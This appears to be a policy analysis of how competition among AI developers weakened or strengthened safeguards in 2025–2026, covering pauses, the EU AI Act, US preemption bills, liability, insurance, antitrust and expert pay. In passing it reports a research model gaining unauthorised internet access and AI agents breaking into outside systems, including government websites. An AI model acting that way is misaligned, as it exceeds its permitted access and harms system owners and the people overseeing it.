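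The spread of frontier safety policies is hard to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom, in which no company would accept a burdensome rule before its rivals had. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's, according to Anthropic, and some companies later copied its filters for questions about biological weapons. Governments have also drawn on these policies in writing laws.

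Companies can also copy looser rules, as the spread of competitor clauses shows. Safeguards are easier to copy when they are cheap. Companies published policies and added filters while still releasing models, but a long pause would cost them far more. The race to the top may therefore work well for moderate improvements but badly for the expensive ones that the most dangerous models would need.

Amodei recognises that Anthropic has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead of them, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that believes in the race to the top has a safety reason to compete hard, which makes it difficult for outsiders, and perhaps for the company itself, to tell when commercial motives have taken over.

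### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its work twice in 2026, so competition had not made it impossible for a leading developer to slow down. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and testing of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains these models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in their containment.

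Anthropic went further on 30 November, pausing the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company will resume releases when its filters against misuse have improved. Amodei also announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

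These decisions count against the strongest claims about competition. Anthropic slowed down nine months after dropping its promise to pause, without knowing that its rivals would do the same. It had also just told investors that it expected AI progress to accelerate sharply, so it slowed down when falling behind might be especially damaging. Perhaps the people running these companies are more willing to give up some of their lead than their written policies suggest.

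The pauses were short, however, and none resembled the pause of several years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require. OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days and followed a specific failure, which made it easier to justify to staff and investors. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before it stopped releasing new frontier models, so it still had a recent product to sell. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

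In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. The small effect is unsurprising, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and other developers can keep working. The estimate leaves out any benefit from improving security during the delay or from rivals following Anthropic's example. But it supports the argument behind version 3.0 that one careful company can do little to slow the field, even if the delay proves that such a company can withstand a wait of a few weeks.

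## AI law, public oversight and liability under pressure to compete

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it complained that governments had begun to put more weight on competitiveness. This is partly true. In 2026 the European Union postponed part of its AI law, and the US Congress debated overriding state AI laws without passing a safety law of its own. But California and New York adopted safety laws despite heavy lobbying, and by autumn 2026 members of Congress were discussing a power to block unsafe models.

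### Why the European Union delayed part of its AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Many of them concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Companies must assess the risks of these systems, keep records and make sure a person can oversee them.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone the high-risk rules. The EU adopted the final text on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

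| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Rules for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement powers of the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
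| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus was part of a wider effort to make European business more competitive. In a 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had argued that heavy regulation was holding back Europe's technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one.

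The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. The Act sets general requirements, and the standards explain in detail how a company can meet them. European standards bodies had missed their deadlines, so companies would have had to prove compliance before anyone had settled what it involved. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, also lists the standards as one cause of the delay.

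The missing standards are a good explanation for the delay. The Commission had proposed to tie the start of the rules to the completion of the standards, with the dates in the table as the latest possible. But missing standards cannot explain why the Omnibus also softened companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, or let more medium-sized firms use simplified paperwork. Those changes fit the competitiveness agenda better.

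Industry did not get everything it might have wanted. The European Parliament and member states rejected the Commission's proposal to stop requiring companies to register certain systems that the companies themselves had judged not to be high-risk. They also gave the AI Office sole power to supervise most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

Pressure to compete delayed European protections against unfair hiring software more than protections against an AI catastrophe, because the Omnibus did not change the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Those rules require developers of the most capable models to test them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

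### The argument about China

In the United States, opponents of AI rules often argue that such rules would help China. The free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity and its allies wrote in the *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) that conflicting state laws threatened national security and economic competitiveness. They asked Congress to override those laws temporarily while it worked out a national framework.

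If this argument were the real reason for the lack of federal rules, competition between countries would clearly have weakened a regulatory safeguard. But the Trump administration has not always acted as if beating China came first. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are useful for training AI, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

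It is hard to believe that a state law requiring safety reports endangers America's lead more than selling Chinese companies hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, even if the sales keep those companies dependent on American technology, as supporters argue. The American industry's interest in both selling chips and avoiding rules explains the two policies more simply. China also regulates its own developers, and since 2023 has required public chatbots to go through a security assessment.

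### Attempts to override state laws

American states have passed many AI laws while Congress has passed few. Companies complain that they may have to follow fifty sets of rules, which is a reasonable concern for a product that people use in every state. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency made the same argument when it exempted national banks from state lending laws in 2004.

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The ban's supporters then tried and failed to add limits on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, an attempt described by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

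President Trump next told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development (Rijo, 2026, *Democrats win Congress*). In *U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified National Framework Governing AI* (2026), Neil Bradley, policy chief of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed an end to the "patchwork" of state rules.

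Congress would not pass an override by itself, so later proposals combined an override with federal safety rules. None had become law by the start of December 2026.

| Proposal | Main safety rules | Effect on state laws | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan, House) | Large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk; fines of up to $1 million a day | Overrides laws on developing models for three years | Draft for comment, June |
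| Senate bill (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | Developers must design products to prevent catastrophes; the government can block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws | Talks at a standstill, late September |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators assess models; a court can block one that poses an imminent risk | Overrides some laws, including California's main safety law | Company promises changes, October |

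According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the House draft would cover developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Fines at the maximum rate of $1 million a day would total $365 million over a year. That could ruin a developer near the revenue threshold, but the largest developers could afford it.

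Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the House bill would turn the minimum standard in state law into a maximum. His point is strongest for risks that nobody has yet recognised, because a state could not respond to them until the three years had passed. Trahan's office replied that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards.

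The Senate proposal would have given the government the most power, although a company could have gone to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By late September there was still no agreement, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

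Federal safety rules failed to pass for several reasons. Fear of losing to China strengthened the demand for an override, but a dispute over testing and the ordinary difficulty of finding 60 votes in the Senate also blocked them.

### The California and New York safety laws

California first tried to pass a strong AI safety law in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to undergo outside audits and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue developers that caused a catastrophe by neglecting their duties. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that it covered only the largest models and ignored whether companies used them in risky settings.

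A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The law does not require a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

New York's law had a similar history. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in December only after lawmakers accepted changes that brought it close to California's. The law still requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

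Rivalry between American states may well have weakened both laws, since governors do not want to lose a rich industry, but it didn't stop them from being enacted. Hochul signed hers little more than a week after Trump's order to sue states over AI laws. One reason the laws survived this rivalry may be that a developer gains little by moving to Texas if the law applies to any model that people in California can use. Bank examiners lacked this protection before 2008, when a bank could escape a strict supervisor by changing its charter.

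### Companies that asked for rules

AI companies have lobbied both for and against AI regulation. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Leading the Future, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to oppose state AI rules and support friendly candidates. Meta set up its own groups. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and in 2026 gave $20 million to a group that backs AI safeguards.

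A company in a race can sincerely want a law imposing limits it would never adopt alone, because the law would restrain its rivals too. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down and asked the US government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development. Askell and colleagues' account of the collective action problem would predict this.

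A company can support regulation in general without supporting a strict law. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October that would have overridden SB 53, which the company had endorsed a year earlier. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have asked a court to block a model only if the model created an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

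Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the language on state laws and reconsider the risk thresholds. The requirement of imminent risk is a weakness, because a model may pose a serious danger long before anyone can show that the danger is imminent.

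### What a victim must prove

Lawsuits might keep companies careful even if regulation is weak. Most claims for accidental harm rely on negligence. The victim must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. American courts often ask whether the missing precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

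It is difficult to hold an AI company liable for harm. The victim cannot easily find out how the company trained and tested its model, and a criminal who misused the model may bear most of the blame. Experts also disagree about which precautions work.

Competition can make negligence law more lenient by changing what counts as reasonable. Courts look partly at what other companies do, so if every developer shortens its testing, a short test starts to look normal. But courts can also find an industry's common practice unreasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners responsible for barges that sank in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

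### The judgment-proof problem

A more basic limit of negligence law is that a firm cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does too little to deter it from causing harm beyond that amount. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

Suppose a developer owns $20 billion and its new model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so a safeguard that removed the risk for $200 million would be well worth the money. But the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is

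0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million

That is a tenth of the safeguard's cost, so a developer that cared only about its own money would leave it out, even if the damage were $10 trillion. For harms well below $20 billion, the threat of a lawsuit would work much better.

The problem does not depend on competition. New Century could not buy back its bad mortgages, and Purdue could not have paid for the opioid epidemic, whatever their rivals had done. Competition makes the problem worse when it leads firms to spend on growth instead of keeping reserves. In October 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No developer could pay for a disaster of that kind, and an existential one might leave no courts to hear the claim.

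### Proposals to change liability

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to help victims prove their cases. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harmful output unless the company proved otherwise.

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, who was steering the directive through the European Parliament, blamed lobbying by technology companies. The timing partly supports his complaint, since the Commission was then starting its campaign to cut regulation. But several governments had doubted that the directive was necessary, because the EU had just revised its rules on defective products.

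The revised rules treat software, including AI, as a product. Its maker must pay if a defect injures someone, damages their property or destroys their personal data, even if the maker was not careless. EU countries must apply these rules to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. European liability law has become stricter for some harms, but the revised rules do not cover others that the directive would have helped with, such as discrimination.

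Members of the US Congress have proposed both limiting and expanding AI developers' liability. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed to protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, as long as the developers published information about how the systems work. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed to let people sue over defective AI systems under federal product liability law. Lummis and Hawley both belong to the Republican Party, which worries about China, so concern about foreign competition does not determine a politician's position on liability.

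None of these proposals solves the judgment-proof problem. A stricter rule on fault makes a company more likely to owe damages but does not increase its ability to pay them. Compulsory insurance could provide the money, if insurers were willing to sell enough of it.

### Insurers that exclude AI

An insurer that covers a company's accidents has a reason to check its safety, but insurers are wary of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

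An executive at the insurance broker Aon told a newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at the same time by one model's mistake. Insurers make money by pooling risks that are mostly independent, but many customers of the same AI model are exposed to the same fault.

Insurers hesitate to cover AI because they have too few past claims to set a price and they fear correlated losses. They would hesitate even if only one company sold AI, so competition between developers has little to do with it. Competition among insurers might instead have led them to sell cheap cover to win customers.

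The exclusions may not always reduce caution. A company without insurance has to pay for ordinary accidents itself, so it has more reason to prevent them. But it no longer has an insurer inspecting it from outside, and its victims lose a source of compensation.

### When competition law stands in the way

If competition makes companies careless, one remedy is for them to agree to slow down together. Antitrust law, which protects customers from companies that agree not to compete, may forbid such an agreement.

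On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to slow its progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They argue that the public statements were part of an illegal agreement and that slower progress would give customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

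The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to a private agreement among rivals, and will have to show that the companies made one, since executives can publicly support the same idea without promising each other anything. Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay but made no commitments similar to Anthropic's.

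Antitrust law may not excuse an agreement between competitors, even if they had a good motive. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped members of an engineers' society from competing on price. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court answered that antitrust law does not allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

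Amodei had seen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety discussions. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that some senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption to the defence bill.

Experts disagree about how much antitrust law needs to change. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter useful cooperation, such as joint testing and sharing information about dangers. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to protect legitimate security work. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Most of the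 antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted clearer guidance from regulators.

Politicians were more hostile. Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Trump administration officials described the request as "moat-digging", or trying to keep out new competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

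Guidance seems better for joint testing and warnings about security flaws, which do not require companies to sell less or improve their products more slowly. A coordinated slowdown would require such limits, and a broad exemption would let the companies decide how long it lasted and who had to join. A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid this, but Congress would have to pass it and has failed to pass even weaker rules. Companies can still act alone, as OpenAI did when it paused its most capable training runs later in September, after the subscribers had sued.

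### Stronger oversight in autumn 2026

Public oversight weakened for much of 2026 while companies relaxed their safety policies, as we would expect if competition were weakening every safeguard at once. In the autumn, however, officials and lawmakers became more demanding.

In September California created systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. In October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents and their safeguards, and later sought testimony from Anthropic executives. Some of this pressure may not be about safety, since Anthropic is fighting the government in a separate case over a Pentagon decision and has said it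 expects disproportionate government scrutiny.

President Trump moved slightly towards oversight on 29 September, two weeks after calling warnings about AI a "hoax". He signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies, who promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. He set up the accord as an alternative to new regulation. In the same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate.

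The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote, though some of them may have been more worried about electricity bills than safety. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists lawmakers' promises to investigate AI companies, chip exports and other technology issues.

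Rijo thinks the election probably ended the attempt to override state laws for the next two years. It does not guarantee a federal safety law, because Trump can veto one and the Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 they need to pass most bills without Republican help. The new committee leaders also have not agreed on which committee should handle AI. States may act sooner, because the Democrats won full control of six more state governments.

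The change came after AI agents broke into or probed outside systems, including government websites, without permission, and an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the companies were "gambling with our lives". These events made the danger visible to voters, who do not lose business when a developer slows down. If the rush to release models helped cause the incidents, competition may have indirectly strengthened oversight.

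The claim that all safeguards weaken together is too strong for AI. Competition probably weakened the companies' promises, helped to delay the EU's high-risk rules and made US state laws milder. It had much less to do with the limits of liability or with insurers' caution. The United States had no general federal AI safety law to weaken, and competition mainly helped to prevent one.

Most of what happened in the autumn consisted of proposals, investigations and promises, which can be dropped when public attention moves on. They may also come too late. Anthropic said in November that it had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. At that point, Congress had still not decided who should test the models.

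## Competition for scarce experts

Whoever tests AI models for the government will need staff who understand how the models work. Few people do, and the companies that build the models can outbid almost any other employer for those people. This shortage is a different kind of shared pressure from a race to release products, although the race makes it worse by driving up pay.

The shortage can affect several safeguards at once because they all depend on the same pool of experts. Regulators need experts to notice when a company's claims are wrong, and outside evaluators need them to design and run tests. Courts rely on expert witnesses to explain whether a developer took reasonable care. Universities need researchers who can study the technology independently and train others. When companies double what they pay, experts become more expensive for all of these institutions.

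Companies' own safety teams are a partial exception. They compete with product teams for the same people, but their employers can pay the most. A shortage of experts might strengthen the technical safeguard while weakening the outer ones, leaving society more dependent on the companies' own work. The best evidence on how such a shortage works comes from finance, where banks and their regulators have competed for staff for decades.

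### Pay at banks and their regulators

*Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2012) traces pay and education in American finance from 1909 to 2006. Until the early 1930s, finance workers earned over 50% more than other private-sector workers. By 1980 they earned about the same, but by 2006 they earned 70% more. Education explains only part of the recent rise. In 1990, finance workers earned no more than equally educated people in other industries, but by 2006 they earned 50% more. Up to half of that premium may have made up for riskier careers.

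Pay and skill in finance fell after the strict banking laws of the 1930s and rose again as governments removed those laws. Regulators' salaries did not keep up. In 1980 top finance executives earned ten times as much as the highest-paid career regulators, and by 2005 more than sixty times as much. Philippon and Reshef concluded that regulators could not attract and keep highly skilled financial workers, and that this might explain why regulators failed to restrain the banks.

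The conclusion is plausible, but Philippon and Reshef measured pay rather than the quality of supervision. The mortgage crisis also gives some reason to doubt it, since Washington Mutual's examiners, for example, understood well enough what was wrong. Lack of skill may be a better explanation in the case of complicated products such as CDOs, whose ratings supervisors accepted.

The shortage also eases when banks are in trouble. VoxEU's *Are bankers paid too much*, an article on the same research, predicted that regulators would hire skilled staff cheaply in 2009, as they had in the 1930s, but by then the financial crisis had already caused damage.

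### Why the ablest regulators might leave in a boom

Bond and Glode (2014), in *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, offer an explanation for why regulators might be less skilled than bankers. In their model, people get an extra benefit from working as regulators, such as a sense of public service. Regulatory agencies can therefore pay less than banks, but the discount matters most for less able workers.

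Let q be a worker's chance of doing a job successfully, p the value of a success to a bank, and Δ the value the worker places on public service. Leaving out the model's other details, competition between banks pushes a banker's average pay up to q × p. A regulator can hire the same person for

(q × p) − Δ

Suppose Δ is $100,000, a regulator has $3 million a year for salaries, and p rises from $500,000 in normal times to $750,000 in a boom.

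| | Chance of success | Salary the regulator must offer | Successful investigations for $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times, abler workers | 0.8 | $300,000 | 8 |
| Normal times, less able workers | 0.4 | $100,000 | 12 |
| Boom, abler workers | 0.8 | $500,000 | 4.8 |
| Boom, less able workers | 0.4 | $200,000 | 6 |

The regulator gets more for its money from less able workers, because the same $100,000 discount is a larger share of their pay. If it employs both more and less able workers and a boom forces it to shrink, it loses the most able first. It then has fewer and less able investigators just as the number of bankers grows, so misbehaviour increases.

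Bond and Glode show that this division of talent isn't necessarily wasteful, since the more capable workers may do more good in banks. Their result depends on two assumptions that may not hold for AI. One is that everyone values public service equally. If the most capable people value it most, a regulator could attract them. The other is that several weak investigators can replace a strong one. In AI, a dozen mediocre testers may never find a model's dangerous ability that one expert would find in a week.

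*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. More regulators left for private jobs in good times, as the model predicts, and better-educated staff left sooner. Of those who became regulators in 1988, 88% stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined two decades later.

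However, booms did not increase departures among highly educated staff more than among others. The study therefore supports the claim that regulators lose staff in booms, but it does not show that they lose their most able staff in particular. It cannot rule this out either, because education is only a rough measure of ability.

### Does the prospect of an industry job make officials lenient?

When industry pays well, the movement of people between government and industry, known as the revolving door, can also influence officials who have not left yet. They have a reason to be lenient and make friends if companies hire former officials for their contacts, but a reason to be rigorous if companies hire them for their expertise, since rigor demonstrates it.

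deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2015), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, examined 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. About 31% later joined private law firms. The lawyers who went to firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher. They obtained larger damages and were more likely to charge the chief executive or refer the case for criminal prosecution. Moving from a typical firm to one at the 75th percentile for such defence work went with 28% higher damages.

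DeHaan and colleagues found tougher results only among lawyers who joined firms specialising in SEC cases. Better lawyers may win more and get better jobs, but ability alone can't easily explain this pattern. The researchers also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. Contacts probably matter more in both settings.

Two other studies also found little sign of favours. In one, Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. If banks were rewarding leniency, fewer should have left at such times. Banks may have been hiring people who could help them with strict rules, and officials who expect this have a reason to prefer complicated rules. The researchers admit that their test is rather crude, because it cannot rule out favours in individual cases.

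Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. The firms became safer in the quarter after the hire, with less debt and smaller swings in their share prices. Firms that hired executives from outside regulation, or from an agency that did not regulate them, showed no such change. Shive and Forster found little evidence of lower fines in the two years before or after the hire. Their data cover only enforcement that agencies made public, so they conclude only that any exchange of favours "is not flagrant".

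The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a law that bars senior federal officials from contacting their former agency on business for a year after they leave, but only if their salary exceeded a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) used the pay records of 22 million federal employees and found that salaries bunched just below the threshold at 33 agencies. It estimates that 49% of staff at those agencies gave up pay, $6,400 on average, to avoid the restriction.

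Agencies where salaries bunched just below the threshold for the restriction on later private employment wrote fewer rules and demanded less paperwork. The SEC was exempt from the restriction until 2013, and bunching began there in 2014. Once the restriction applied, SEC lawyers paid above the threshold had less to gain from private employers, and they took more enforcement action. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of people who choose different careers.

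These findings may be compatible with those of deHaan and colleagues, who studied only cases the SEC had already filed. A lawyer who impresses a future employer by winning a public case can also please that employer by leaving other cases unopened. The effect of the revolving door therefore seems to depend on whether outsiders can see the decision and whether employers want skill or contacts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) similarly argues that limits on officials' later jobs should vary with the agency and the new role.

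An AI evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has good reason to publish an impressive test, but might be tempted to be lenient in less visible decisions, such as which abilities to test or how strongly to word a private warning. We do not yet have studies showing whether this happens.

### What AI companies pay

In 2025 Meta offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, the *New York Times* reported. Only a handful of people get such offers, but OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Meanwhile, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was advertising technical jobs at up to about £145,000, and most American civil servants could not earn more than about $195,000.

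The share of new AI doctorates who stay in academia has also fallen. Stanford University's AI Index reports that in 2011 about 41% of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada went to industry, and a similar share stayed in academia. By 2022 industry took 71% and academia 20%. A smaller share need not mean fewer academics, because the number of doctorates can grow. Researchers also leave for computing power that universities cannot afford. Representative Jay Obernolte has warned that advanced research might soon happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that overall US federal research funding is set to fall in 2027, so universities may not get much more help.

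The effect on courts is less well documented, because few lawsuits over AI developers' precautions have reached trial, but the worry is reasonable. Someone suing a developer needs an expert to say which precaution it should have taken, and many people who know the answer work for developers or hope to.

Some prominent people have left public oversight for companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI Safety Institute, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic. Karnofsky worked with the evaluator METR before joining Anthropic. Others have moved the other way. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before joining the UK's AI Security Institute, and became its vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, also came from industry.

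These moves give public bodies knowledge they could not easily get otherwise, but they also mean the people checking AI often have the same background as the people building it. GovAI, for example, reported that in 2025 alumni of its programmes went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK institute. If people who trained together share a mistaken assumption, then even with enough staff, several safeguards may miss the same danger, as happened before Fukushima.

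### A shortage of people, money or political will?

The British and American institutes recruit in the same market, so comparing them helps to separate these explanations. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff despite paying far less than companies do. It partly credits a special structure that lets it operate like a startup within the government. Many recruits presumably also care about the work. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

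The American counterpart, long called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, receives $10 million a year. That is about one-eighth of the British budget (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026) and roughly the stock awarded to seven OpenAI employees in 2025, based on the average per employee. A House committee approved a bill in June that would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million and the removal of a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. He withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures.

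Better pay would not have solved the center's other problems. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, although an official said everyone had understood the job to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center then stopped publishing its research. Former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could mute findings that companies dislike, while supporters think it could bring the center more influence and money.

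Political choices therefore explain the center's weakness better than a shortage of experts does. Industry does not seem to have wanted all of these choices, since OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

An evaluator with enough staff can still lack the money for thorough tests. The UK institute warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests may understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, because results depend on how much computing power the testers use. It wrote that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

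Still, more money does not quickly produce experienced staff. Fees from drug companies ended the FDA's shortage of reviewers after 1992, but the agency could draw on a large supply of doctors and pharmacologists. If the supply of AI experts is nearly fixed for a few years, a new evaluator has to take many of its staff from existing safeguards. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has started working with some. California is also certifying evaluators and registering auditors. Each plan may be sensible, but if they rely on the same few hundred people, together they add less protection than they seem to.

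### Scarce staff can make demands

Scarce experts are hard to replace, which also gives them power over their employers. This helps to explain the effect of hiring that Amodei describes.

Google employees used this power in 2018. Thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

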